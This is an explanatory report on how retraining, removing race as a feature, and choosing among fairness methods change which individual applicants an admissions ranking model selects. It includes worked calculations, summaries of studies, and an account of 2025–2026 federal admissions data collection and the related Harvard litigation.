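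The past decisions also involve chance. A reader might have admitted a borderline applicant on one day and rejected the same person on another, but the bootstrap copies each recorded decision unchanged. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) studied this kind of chance in *Observational Multiplicity*, using about 13 million home loans from Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model, the type used in the admissions study, to predict whether a borrower would fall 30 days behind on payments. They then simulated new outcomes for the same borrowers from the model's predicted probabilities, retrained the model on these outcomes and measured how much each borrower's predicted probability varied.

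The typical variation was less than 1 percentage point for 98 percent of the loans and about 15 points for the least stable loan. George and colleagues also showed, for a simpler type of model, that predictions vary more for people who have few others like them in the data. In their example, everyone in a group has the same features, and the variance of the predicted probability is p × (1 − p) / n, where p is the group's true probability and n is its size. If p is 0.5, the typical variation is 5 percentage points in a group of 100 people and half a point in a group of 10,000. Applicants with unusual backgrounds may be harder to rank consistently for the same reason. Even small variations can change who is selected when many people are close to a cutoff.

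Model multiplicity does not always cause this much disagreement. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they built many simple scoring models with similar accuracy. The models agreed about individuals substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. Singh and Castillo also restricted the direction in which each feature could change the score, so that progress in rehabilitation could only lower a person's risk score. A boosted tree model with 302 raw features can fit random variation in one sample far more closely than these simple models can. A college would have to test its own model, because neither the admissions result nor the Catalan one necessarily holds elsewhere.

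### Why a single ranking can be arbitrary

A college uses a single model, and its ranking is not arbitrary in three respects. The model gives the same application the same score every time, and it applies the same rules to everyone in the pool. It is also probably somewhat more accurate than most of the thousand bootstrap models, because it is trained on all the past applications, while each of them was trained on about 63 percent.

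It is arbitrary that the college ended up with this model rather than another that the same procedure could have produced. George and colleagues describe the final model as a single draw from a random process that begins when the data are collected. If a somewhat different group of people had applied in 2020, the college would have trained a different model and would have had equally good reason to use it.

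If only 400 of the 1,000 models place an applicant in the top pool, the applicant's result depends on which model the college uses. The college can defend its training method and its use of all the available data, but the same defence would apply equally to a model that gave this applicant the opposite result. The choice of model makes no difference for an applicant whom all 1,000 models include.

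The college cannot tell from a single list of the top pool which applicants would reach it consistently. Self-consistency describes the training process, so measuring it requires more than one model. An applicant's score may help, because people near the cutoff are probably more likely to cross it when the model is retrained, but the score does not show how far from the cutoff this uncertainty extends.

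### Consistency without quality

The simple ranking by mathematics course and test score has no arbitrariness in this sense, because it does not learn from past applications and resampling them cannot change its order. But it was much worse than the race-aware model at finding applicants whom the university had admitted or waitlisted. Its scores were also so coarse that many applicants tied, and 21 percent of the pool scored high enough for the top 20 percent. An office with room for exactly 20 percent would have to leave out about 150 people with the same score as others it included. If it chose among the tied applicants at random, some arbitrariness would return.

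A learned model can be consistently wrong, too. Lockfisch and colleagues found medical images that all 50 copies of a network misclassified in the same way. A ranking model could similarly place a strong applicant near the bottom every time, with perfect self-consistency, because past reviewers undervalued people with similar applications.

### Contradictory rankings by language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can rank people without any training on past decisions. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Rank?* with three open models far smaller than today's leading ones: Llama and DeepSeek models with 8 billion parameters each and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The researchers used records of 1,584 households seeking homeless services in St. Louis, divided into single adults, families and young people, and of 500 emergency patients at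 a Boston hospital.

Researchers showed a model two cases at a time and asked which should have priority. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so they chose 40 percent of the pairs at random. An algorithm then turned the answers into a full ranking. They repeated the process with another random selection of pairs.

The answers sometimes formed a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The researchers summarised these contradictions in a coefficient that is 1 when there are no circles and 0 when there are as many as possible. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, so roughly 2 to 5 percent of all groups of three were circular. A ranking model that gives every applicant one number cannot produce circles, although its order can change when a college retrains it.

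The researchers compared the two runs by subtracting the share of pairs in the opposite order from the share in the same order. The reported results were at least 0.85, so at most about 7.5 percent of pairs switched order. Some of the switching came from the random choice of pairs rather than a change in the model's judgment.

The model that gave the fewest circular answers did not produce the most stable rankings. For families, Qwen scored lowest for avoiding circular answers (0.79) but highest for agreement between runs (0.93). Llama scored 0.87 and 0.88, respectively. Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring both before relying on a ranking, because the remedies differ. More comparisons can make the final order more stable but do not stop a model from giving circular answers.

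## Does removing race change which individuals are reliably ranked highly?

Removing race from the ranking model cut the share of applicants who reliably reach the top pool from 9 to 5 percent and raised the share with uncertain results from 31 to 42 percent. Lee, Harvey and colleagues found this by retraining the race-aware and race-blind models 1,000 times each. Removing race also raised or lowered many applicants' chances of reaching the top pool, which is a separate effect from the change in consistency. The ranking became less consistent for most racial groups. It became slightly more consistent for Black applicants because the race-blind model left them out of the top pool more often.

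### Fewer reliable places

The table uses the same standard as before, a self-consistency of at least 0.95.

| | Race-aware model | Race-blind model | Change in number of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably top | 9% | 5% | about 600 fewer |
| Uncertain | 31% | 42% | about 1,700 more |
| Reliably not top | 60% | 53% | about 1,100 fewer |

The race-blind model was also less consistent at every other threshold. These percentages apply only to a top pool of 20 percent, because the researchers tested other pool sizes only for their group results.

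The top pool has about 3,100 places under both models. Reliably top applicants fill a little under half of them under the race-aware model and about a quarter under the race-blind one. Uncertain applicants take most of the rest. Their average chance of a place is about one in three in both cases, but removing race increases their number from about 4,800 to 6,500.

Removing race leaves some applicants better off. The race-aware model almost never selected applicants who were reliably not top, and removing race shrank that class by about 1,100 people, or 12 percent. But the reliably top class shrank by 44 percent.

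These are net changes, and the paper does not report how many of the 9 percent who are reliably top under the race-aware model are also among the 5 percent who are reliably top under the race-blind one. If all of the 5 percent are also in the 9 percent, about 600 people lost a reliable place when race was removed and nobody gained one. If the two groups do not overlap, all 1,400 lost theirs and almost 800 others gained one. A table of applicants by their class under both models would show the overlap.

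### The arbitrariness ratio

Sorting applicants into three classes hides some differences, because self-consistency of 0.94 and 0.5 both count as uncertain. The researchers therefore also compared arbitrariness averaged over the whole pool, which is the share of applicants about whom two retrained models disagree. The arbitrariness ratio divides one such average by another:

ar = average arbitrariness in one set of models / average arbitrariness in a reference set

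Two race-blind models disagree on 39 percent more applicants than two race-aware models do (a ratio of 1.39). This increase is relative, so it could be a rise from 10 to 13.9 percent of applicants, or from 5 to about 7 percent.

The researchers then combined 500 race-aware and 500 race-blind models and calculated self-consistency across all 1,000. They compared the result with the self-consistency of each policy's models alone, both for all applicants and for those whom more than half of the models placed in the top pool.

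| Models | Reference | All applicants | Usually top-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | Race-aware | 1.39 | not reported |
| Mix of both | Race-aware | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| Mix of both | Race-blind | 1.19 | 1.26 |

All of these differences were statistically significant.

### Separating retraining noise from the policy's own effect

Retraining can make two models in the mix disagree about an applicant even when they follow the same policy. If they follow different policies, they may also disagree because the applicant has a better chance under one than under the other. A short calculation separates these two sources of disagreement.

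Suppose an applicant reaches the top pool with probability p under the race-aware policy and q under the race-blind policy. Two race-aware models disagree when one selects the applicant and the other does not, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). For two race-blind models, the probability is 2q(1 − q). A model drawn at random from an equal mix selects the applicant with probability m = (p + q)/2, so two such models disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). Substituting for m and rearranging gives:

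disagreement in the mix = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²/2

The first two terms add up to the average disagreement within the two policies, which is retraining noise. The last term depends only on the gap between p and q, so it measures the effect of changing the policy.

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5 for an applicant, two race-aware models disagree 18 percent of the time and two race-blind models 50 percent, for an average of 34 percent. The policy itself adds 0.4²/2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, so two models drawn from the mix disagree 42 percent of the time. The table compares this applicant with two others.

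| p | q | Retraining noise | Policy's own effect | Disagreement in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two applicants have the same disagreement in the mix, but for different reasons. One has a 50% chance of a place under either policy, while the other applicant is certain of a place under one policy but has no chance under the other.

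The formula also holds for averages over all applicants, so the ratios that Lee, Harvey and colleagues published are enough to apply it to the whole pool, although they did not make this calculation. If average disagreement is 1 among race-aware models, it is 1.39 among race-blind models and 1.66 in the mix. Subtracting the average of the first two, 1.195, from 1.66 leaves about 0.47 for the policy's own effect. That is about 28 percent of the disagreement in the mix, and the other 72 percent is retraining noise.

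The paper attributes the whole increase from 1 to 1.66 to the policy change, which is broadly correct, but the increase has two parts. About 70 percent of it comes from applicants whose chances differ between the policies. The rest arises because rankings vary more from one race-blind model to another.

The result also depends on which policy is used as the reference. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, reported about 70 percent more arbitrariness across policies than within a given policy when the race-aware policy was the reference. The figure was 19 percent when the race-blind policy was the reference.

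### What happens when a college switches models

The mix understates the effect of actually switching policies. A college that switches replaces a race-aware model with a race-blind one, but only half of the pairs in the mix contain one model of each kind. In those pairs, the effect of the policy itself is (p − q)², twice the effect across the whole mix.

By the same published ratios, switching from a race-aware to a race-blind model would change about 2.1 times as many applicants' results as retraining the race-aware model. Removing race would account for about 44 percent of the disagreement between the old and new models, and retraining noise for the other 56 percent.

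When a new model replaces an old one, some predictions flip, which researchers call predictive churn. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) estimated how much churn to expect by comparing near-optimal models that could each replace the current one. Similarly, before changing its policy, a college could measure how many applicants enter or leave the top pool after an ordinary retraining, and then how many do so when it also removes race. Without the first number, it might attribute many changes to the new policy that would have happened anyway.

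The policy's own effect includes both the fall in the under-represented minority (URM) share of the top pool and any changes in ranking among applicants of the same group. The published ratios do not show how much each contributes.

### Applicants who are usually at the top

The mix raised arbitrariness more for usually top-ranked applicants, to 1.86 times the race-aware level and 1.26 times the race-blind level. Dividing these ratios implies that race-blind models disagreed roughly 48 percent more than race-aware models did about these applicants. The policy difference itself then accounts for about a third of the disagreement in the mix. These estimates hold only if all the figures describe the same applicants, and the paper does not specify which policy's models determined who was usually top-ranked.

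If the researchers used the race-aware models to choose the group, that choice partly explains the larger increase in arbitrariness. Everyone in the group would have started with a chance above one half, and the chances of those almost certain of a place could barely rise but could fall a lot. An applicant whose chance falls from 0.99 to 0.8 goes from an arbitrariness of 0.02 to 0.32. The group would exclude applicants whose chance rose from low to high.

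### Results by race

Arbitrariness rose for Hispanic, Asian, white, multiracial, and Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander applicants, and for those who did not report their race. It fell slightly for Black applicants. The pool had too few American Indian and Alaska Native applicants to show a statistically significant change.

The result for Pacific Islander applicants is the weakest of these. It was not significant in the first version of the study, which used the Bonferroni correction, a strict safeguard against chance findings when researchers run many tests. The published version used the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and the result was significant, with a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

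Arbitrariness fell for Black applicants because the race-blind model more consistently left them out of the top pool. An applicant's arbitrariness is 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a place in that pool. It is highest when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. If a Black applicant's chance fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the applicant would miss the top pool 90% of the time, and arbitrariness would fall from 0.48 to 0.18.

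Arbitrariness can also rise when an applicant becomes much better off. If an Asian applicant's chance rose from 0.05 to 0.3, for example, arbitrariness would rise from about 0.10 to 0.42. Interpreting a change in a group's arbitrariness therefore requires knowing how its share of the top pool changed.

When race was removed, arbitrariness fell for Black applicants but rose for Hispanic applicants, a difference that a single figure for URM applicants would hide. One possible reason is that removing race left more Hispanic applicants with middling chances and more Black applicants with very low ones, but the paper does not report how these chances were distributed within each group.

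### Why the race-blind ranking may be less consistent

Lee, Harvey and colleagues do not explain why removing race made the ranking less consistent. A likely reason is that the model was trained to predict decisions that had taken race into account. Race strongly predicted those decisions, so removing it may have left more applicants with similar scores near the cutoff, where small differences between training samples can change who gets a place.

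Suppose two applicants have nearly identical applications, but only one is from an underrepresented minority group. A race-aware model might give them 12 and 3 percent probabilities of admission. If the cutoff is 5 percent and retraining changes each probability by up to 1 percentage point, neither applicant crosses it. A race-blind model would have to give both about the same probability, perhaps 4.5 percent, so retraining could move either applicant above or below the cutoff.

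The group results give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If the office knew only whether applicants were URM and filled each group's places by lottery, the race-aware model's division of places would give URM applicants a 65 percent chance of a place and everyone else 11 percent. Two draws would then give different results for 24 percent of all applicants. With the race-blind division, the chances would be 25 and 19 percent, and two draws would give different results for 32 percent.

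That is an increase of about a third, not far from the measured 39 percent. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the real models also used hundreds of other features and disagreed less often than these lotteries would. But the calculation shows that losing one strong predictor can have an effect of this size. In the calculation, disagreement rises among non-URM applicants and falls among URM applicants. This matches the direction of the measured changes for white, Asian and Black applicants, but not for Hispanic applicants, among whom disagreement rose.

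Research on noisy data, in which some recorded outcomes are wrong or random, indirectly supports the explanation. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that randomly flipping outcomes makes a model's errors more variable. They also found that the predictions of equally good models tend to differ more as this noise increases.

Removing race does not change any past decision, but it can have an effect similar to the random noise in the theory. Two applicants with the same remaining features may have received different decisions, which those features cannot explain. The comparison is imperfect because the influence of race followed a pattern that other features can partly reproduce.

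Those other features may add to the disagreement. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points out that when several predictors are closely related, an algorithm keeps whichever happen to be most useful and may drop the rest. Race-blind models trained on different samples might therefore rely on different substitutes for race. To test this, researchers would need to compare the features the 1,000 models used.

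### Evidence from other models

Other research supports the first step of the explanation, that race helped predict admission decisions before the 2023 ruling. *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (Puelz, 2026) analysed more than 11,000 applications to Texas Tech's medical school from the 2021 and 2022 cycles. The school favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white and Asian applicants with similar grades and entrance exam scores. A model trained on those decisions would probably also use race if race were one of its inputs.

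Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, measured what such a model loses without this information. They used 13,248 applications to a selective American institution from the 2019–20 cycle, set aside 2,650 for testing, and selected the 1,509 that the model ranked highest. This pool was much larger than a top fifth because they matched its size to the pool the institution had formed with test scores.

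The full model's pool contained 91.9 percent of the applicants the institution had admitted. Removing race, sex, family income, citizenship and other sensitive features lowered this to 87.1 percent, or about 15 fewer of the 309 admitted applicants. The share of underrepresented minority applicants in the pool fell from 22.9 to 14.6 percent, which was also their share of all applicants. Removing SAT subject test scores did not change the percentage of admitted applicants in the pool.

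These results show that the sensitive features carried information about past decisions, but they don't show how much of it came from race. Sex probably also mattered, since the share of women in the pool fell from 40.0 to 31.5 percent. The researchers did not retrain the model many times to see whether individual results became less consistent.

The explanation implies that removing race should matter much less when race barely predicts the outcome. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, studied such a case at a large public university. They trained models to predict which students would not return after a year, with and without four features: gender, underrepresented minority status, financial need and whether the student was the first in the family to attend college. On their own, these features explained almost none of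 the variation in who dropped out.

Removing the four features left accuracy at 83.9 percent for residential students and lowered it only from 75.8 to 75.6 percent for online students. Individual rankings also changed little. Among the 14,275 residential students in the test, the average URM student was 23 places lower on the list of dropout risk when the model used the four features than when it did not.

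Large movements in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but the statistics that Yu and colleagues report imply that students typically moved about 240 places, or less than 2 percent of the list. This fits the explanation, although the comparison with admissions is loose. The study ranked enrolled students rather than applicants, and it did not measure how much retraining alone would have moved them.

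*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) found that the effect of removing a sensitive feature also varied across four policy settings outside admissions. Removing the feature somewhat reduced disparities between groups in school crowdfunding and student outcomes. Removing race slightly increased them in a model of jail inmates' mental health, and removing the sensitive feature from a model of housing safety had no effect on disparities or accuracy. These results are about groups rather than individuals, but they are a reason not to assume that the admissions findings apply to every ranking model.

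### Tests with other targets and features

The most direct test of the explanation would be to remove race from models trained on a different target. Lee, Harvey and colleagues trained models to predict whether the university had admitted or waitlisted an applicant, but reported only group results for them. Race should predict this outcome less well, because the waitlist had a much lower URM share than the admitted group. If the explanation is right, removing race from these models should increase arbitrariness by less than 39 percent.

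The study also reported individual results only for the race-aware and race-blind models. Retraining the version without intended major would test whether removing another important feature reduces consistency in a similar way. If it does, the loss of consistency is a general effect of removing useful information from a model. Otherwise, race had an unusually large role in these decisions.

The paper also does not report how many admitted applicants were in the race-blind top pool. It gives only a combined share for admitted and waitlisted applicants, which rose slightly when race was removed. If the explanation is right, the race-blind model should find fewer admitted applicants, as happened in the study by Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims. The combined share could hide such a fall if the model also found more waitlisted applicants.

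Past race-conscious admissions decisions are not the only reason that removing race can change who ranks highly. In the simulation from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, the models predicted college grades instead of admissions decisions, and removing race still changed individual rankings. A similar change here would add to the policy's own effect, but it would not necessarily make the rankings from retrained models differ more from one another.

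Colleges now have several cycles of decisions made after the ruling, which could help distinguish these possibilities. If the race-blind model was inconsistent because it was imitating race-conscious decisions, training it only on the newer decisions should make it more consistent, provided the college has enough of them. Adding the newer decisions to the old records would help less, because some of the decisions used for training would still depend on race, which the model isn't given.

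## Why can a group fairness check miss changes to individuals?

A group fairness check depends only on totals and averages, so a new model can pass it even if it selects entirely different people. Conversely, a model can give each applicant the same result every time a college retrains it and still reject most of a group. US officials have begun to collect admissions averages by race, which can also miss changes to individuals.

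### Equal shares, different people

Suppose 100 applicants belong to two groups of 50, A and B, and an admissions office can review 20 of them first. The old model selects A1 to A10 and B1 to B10, and the new model selects A11 to A20 and B11 to B20. All 20 places go to different applicants, but under both models each group has half the places and a selection rate of 20 percent. Each group's average score also stays the same if the newly selected applicants swapped scores with those they replaced in their own group.

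Suppose an admissions algorithm selects 20 people from two groups of 50. Requiring ten places for each group rules out roughly four-fifths of all possible lists of 20 names. But there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 people from each group, so about 10²⁰ lists remain, and a group fairness check gives the same result for all of them.

A change in group shares shows only the minimum proportion of the pool that has changed. After race was removed, the under-represented minority (URM) share of the top pool fell by 33 points, so at least 33% of the pool had been replaced. When the shares stay the same, that minimum is zero, even if different people are in the pool.

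Checking smaller groups, such as low-income Hispanic applicants, would catch some swaps that checking a broad category misses. It would still miss any swap within the smaller group, and the shares of very small groups vary a lot by chance.

### Removing intended major

When Lee, Harvey and colleagues removed only the applicant's intended major from the race-aware model, the URM share of the top pool fell only from 53 to 52 percent. A group fairness check would therefore show almost no effect.

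Based on the URM figures alone, anywhere from about 30 to about 2,400 of the 3,108 places in the top pool could have gone to different people. The minimum comes from the one-point fall in the URM share. The maximum is below 3,108 because each model selected more than 1,600 of the roughly 2,530 URM applicants, so at least 730 people must have been on both lists. The first-generation share rose by about two points, which raises the minimum to about 60 places but leaves the maximum far above it.

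Removing the major may have changed many applicants' rankings. Because places in popular subjects are limited, a model that uses the major may rank a computer science applicant below an equally strong applicant in a less crowded field, and removing the major would reduce that difference. If URM applicants choose computer science about as often as others do, most of the resulting swaps would not change the URM share. But the group results are also consistent with the major having had little influence on the ranking, in which case few applicants changed rank.

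The study has no individual-level results for this model that could settle the question. The abstract of its first version states that excluding race has a greater impact than excluding intended major, which is true of the top pool's diversity but may not be of the number of individuals affected. The researchers retrained the version without the major 1,000 times to calculate margins of error for its group shares, and they could use the same models to count how many applicants moved into or out of the top pool.

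*The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* found that the switch to holistic review at the University of California, Los Angeles, had most of its effect within racial and ethnic groups. Anyone who looked only at the share of underrepresented minority students would have missed most of that effect.

### Treating similar people similarly

Research on fair algorithms usually distinguishes group fairness from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues turned the principle into a mathematical condition in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). For a decision to select or reject someone, it is:

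|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the two applicants' chances of selection, and d(x, y) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision. If d(x, y) is 0.05, their chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues proposed the condition partly because equal group shares can hide deliberate mistreatment. For example, an employer could interview equal numbers of candidates from two groups, but choose the strongest from one and the weakest from the other. The employer would pass a check on group shares, and could then cite the second group's poor results as a reason not to hire from it.

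Individual fairness compares two applicants under the same procedure, while self-consistency compares one applicant's results under two retrained models. A lottery fully satisfies individual fairness because everyone has the same chance, but its results are inconsistent. A fixed test-score cutoff is consistent, yet two applicants one point apart can have chances of 0 and 100 percent.

Choosing d is the difficult part. Two applicants may have the same grades but different test scores, and the one with the lower score may have attended a school that offers no calculus. The college has to decide how similar they are, because the condition does not specify it.

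Binns argued in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) that this choice explains much of the supposed conflict between the two kinds of fairness. Both can reflect the same view about which inequalities are unjust. If a college believes that unequal schooling lowered one group's scores, it has a reason both to care about that group's share of places and to treat an applicant from a poorly equipped school as similar to a somewhat higher-scoring applicant from a better one. A conflict arises when the college corrects for unequal schooling in its group measure but ignores it when comparing individuals.

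This argument about principles is persuasive, but even if the two goals are compatible, a college still has to measure whether a particular model meets both.

Most methods for correcting biased models address only group fairness, according to *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018). The paper's method starts with the people whose individual results are probably biased and changes those results to meet a group fairness requirement. In most of six tests, it did better than two earlier methods on accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness combined.

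### Equally fair models that affect different people

Several methods can bring a model to the same level of group fairness. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) tested whether these methods change the same people's results. The researchers trained a neural network for accuracy alone on each of five datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. They then applied five correction methods that aim for demographic parity, meaning that two groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate. They adjusted the methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness, and recorded whose predictions each one changed.

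The overlap between the methods is the number of people whose predictions every method changed, divided by the number whose predictions at least one method changed. It was below 9 percent on every dataset and below 2 percent on the credit data.

These figures need some care because the methods did not all change the same number of predictions. If one method changes predictions for 1 percent of people and another for 10 percent, the overlap cannot exceed 10 percent, even if the larger group includes everyone in the smaller one. The table shows the maximum overlap calculated this way from the average numbers that Krco and colleagues report.

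| Dataset | Fewest people changed by any method | Most people changed by any method | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.6% | 18.9% | 45% |
| Bank | 1.7% | 9.4% | 18% |
| COMPAS | 13.6% | 31.1% | 44% |
| Credit | 0.4% | 18.4% | 2% |
| Dutch | 18.2% | 47.7% | 38% |

The striking result for the credit data therefore follows mostly from arithmetic. But on Adult, COMPAS and Dutch, the measured overlap was less than a quarter of the maximum possible, so the methods did affect different people. The measure is also strict, because it counts a disagreement even when four of the five methods changed a person's prediction.

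Running the same method again could change predictions for different people too. One method, which builds the fairness requirement into training, changed an average of 19 percent of predictions on the Adult dataset over ten runs, but only 0.06 percent of people had their prediction changed in all ten. On COMPAS, it changed an average of 31 percent of predictions, for almost the same people every time. Another method, which adjusts the original model's predictions by a fixed rule, always changed predictions for the same people.

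The corrected models also differed in how many people they favoured. On the Adult dataset, one method gave a favourable prediction to about 17 percent of people and another to about 9 percent, although both treated men and women about equally by the fairness measure. A top pool always has the same number of places, so this difference could not occur there, but two models could still fill each group's places with different people.

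In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied whether correcting a model for group fairness makes individual results less consistent. They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and then applied the same correction to each. One experiment used data on 50,000 students who took Brazil's national college entrance exam. The models predicted whether a student would score high or low in the humanities.

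The researchers compared white and Asian students with all others, using this measure of group unfairness:

gap = ½ × (|TPR₁ − TPR₂| + |FPR₁ − FPR₂|)

TPR is the share of actual high scorers the model correctly predicts will score high. FPR is the share of actual low scorers it wrongly predicts will score high. The subscripts refer to the two groups, and a gap of 0 means the model has the same TPR and FPR for both groups.

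The corrections reduced the gap between groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67 to 66 percent, so the corrected models were clearly better by these measures. But with two of the correction methods, about half the students' scores varied much more from one model to another than before correction, while the other half's varied less. A third method produced models that agreed on 90 percent of students, so the problem depends on the method.

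In another experiment, with data on American high school students, the uncorrected models mostly agreed about each student. After the correction, they still agreed about roughly half of the students but split about evenly on another 20 percent.

A fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models even though it reduces the number of acceptable ones. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that has only one setting, a cutoff score. Without a fairness requirement, one cutoff is the most accurate, and everyone who trains the model should choose it. But that cutoff has a fairness gap of 0.15. If the rules allow a gap of at most 0.10, it is no longer available, and two others tie for the best accuracy. People whose scores lie between those two cutoffs then get different results depending on which one the college picks.

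They also proved that if m models are each wrong about a fraction ε of people and are equally accurate for every group, the share of people who receive conflicting predictions can be as high as m × ε, up to 100 percent. Ten models that are each wrong about 10 percent of people could therefore give conflicting predictions for everyone. This worst case requires that no two models are wrong about the same person, and real models usually share many mistakes.

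In the Brazilian experiment, averaging the scores of 30 corrected models reduced the variation to about its original level and kept the gap low. A college therefore does not have to accept less consistent results to achieve group fairness.

The two experiments show that a model can meet a demanding group standard with almost no loss of accuracy, while its effects on individuals depend on the choice of method or a random starting value. Neither experiment directly predicts what happens in admissions, because the correction methods use each person's group, which a race-blind model does not, and both studies classified people without limiting the number of places.

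### When consistency hides exclusion

A college that measures only consistency can miss differences between groups. Suppose the model in the example with 100 applicants selects A1 to A20 after every retraining. Everyone has a self-consistency of 1, the highest possible value, but nobody in group B ever gets a place. Long and colleagues illustrate a similar case with two models that never disagree about anyone but are both less accurate for one group than for the other.

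A low selection rate guarantees a good consistency score. If a group's selection rate is r, the average arbitrariness of its members cannot exceed 2r(1 − r), the level a lottery would produce. The table shows the effect on self-consistency.

| Group's selection rate | Lowest possible average self-consistency |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.905 |
| 2% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.98 |

A group with a 2 percent selection rate would have an average self-consistency of at least 0.96 even if the college filled its few places at random. So the slight fall in arbitrariness among Black applicants after race was removed was not good for them.

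The simple ranking by mathematics course and test score is a more realistic example of the same problem. Lee, Harvey and colleagues warn that it probably penalises URM applicants for things they cannot control, and because the ranking is perfectly consistent, it would do so every time.

### What federal officials collect

The main federal source of admissions figures by race is the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), which the Education Department introduced after a presidential order in August 2025. Colleges must report the test scores, grades and family incomes of their applicants, admitted students and enrolled students, broken down by race and sex. The figures are meant to help officials judge whether colleges have obeyed the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling.

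The first round asked for seven years of data, and many colleges did not have all of it. Cook and Keller (2026) surveyed staff who handle such data in *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting*, a study for the Urban Institute, a think tank, and the Association for Institutional Research. *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* (Alonso, 2026) reported that, of the 596 institutions that responded, only 17 percent had all the undergraduate data and 15 percent had all the graduate data. About two-thirds needed at least the 200 hours the department had expected, and 87 percent said that unclear definitions made the work harder.

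Some colleges had changed software or staff over the seven years. Others had not kept records of applicants who never enrolled, sometimes because of state or college rules on how long to keep data. Those applicants include the ones a college rejected, so without their records officials cannot study fairness by comparing the people a college admitted with those it turned away. If colleges interpreted the same question differently, that could also create differences between them that have nothing to do with admissions.

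The department had skipped the expert panel that normally reviews new data requirements. In March 2026, 17 Democratic state attorneys general sued over ACTS, arguing that the department had rushed it and put students' privacy at risk. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in April. The judge found that the government probably has the authority to collect the data but called the way it introduced the requirement "rushed and chaotic" (Rahman, 2026, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*).

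The Justice Department has asked Harvard for much more detailed records, covering five years of individual applicants to the undergraduate college, the law school and the medical school. The records would include each person's race, grades, test scores, essays, activities and admissions result. The department sued for the data in February 2026, saying that Harvard had not provided it. The lawsuit did not itself accuse Harvard of discriminating, as The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Asks Judge to Toss Admissions Lawsuit, Citing Procedural Failures* (2026) noted.

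Harvard argued that the department had ignored its objections to the scope and burden of the requests. *Federal Judge Dismisses Admissions Lawsuit Against Harvard* (Chiasson and Spenner, 2026) reports that Judge Myong Joun dismissed the case on November 2, 2026, because the government had not shown that it took the necessary steps to seek voluntary compliance before suing. He did not decide whether Harvard had discriminated or whether it must eventually hand over the records. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the government can try again. *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed—for Now* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the department said it would file an amended complaint.

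### What averages by race can show

The government argues for collecting these figures because colleges receive public money and the public should be able to see whether they still use racial preferences. Education Secretary Linda McMahon said officials would not let colleges presume that students' "skin color matters more than their hard work and accomplishments". Averages can give officials a reason to investigate if admitted students of one race have much lower grades and test scores than those of another, or if a gap that existed before the ruling has not changed.

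But the presence or absence of a gap does not prove whether a college treated everyone alike. The table shows two imaginary colleges that admit applicants by test score.

| | College 1 | College 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of group A applicants | 70, 74, 84, 96 | 65, 65, 72, 98 |
| Scores of group B applicants | 70, 74, 81, 85 | 50, 80, 85, 85 |
| Cutoff for group A | 80 | 70 |
| Cutoff for group B | 80 | 85 |
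| Average score of admitted group A applicants | 90 | 85 |
| Average score of admitted group B applicants | 83 | 85 |

College 1 applies the same cutoff to everyone, but the average scores of its admitted students differ by seven points between the groups because group A includes an applicant with a very high score. College 2 openly favours group A, rejecting a group B applicant who scored 80 while admitting a group A applicant who scored 72. Yet its two groups have the same admission rate and the same average score, both among admitted students and among all applicants. A reviewer would need records of individual applicants to see the difference in treatment.

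The best argument for the Justice Department's request to Harvard is that a group fairness check can miss changes to individuals. With individual records, investigators can compare applicants of different races who have similar grades, scores and activities. They still have to decide which applicants count as similar, which is the same problem as choosing d in the formula for individual fairness. Detailed records also put privacy at greater risk than averages do, especially when they include essays.

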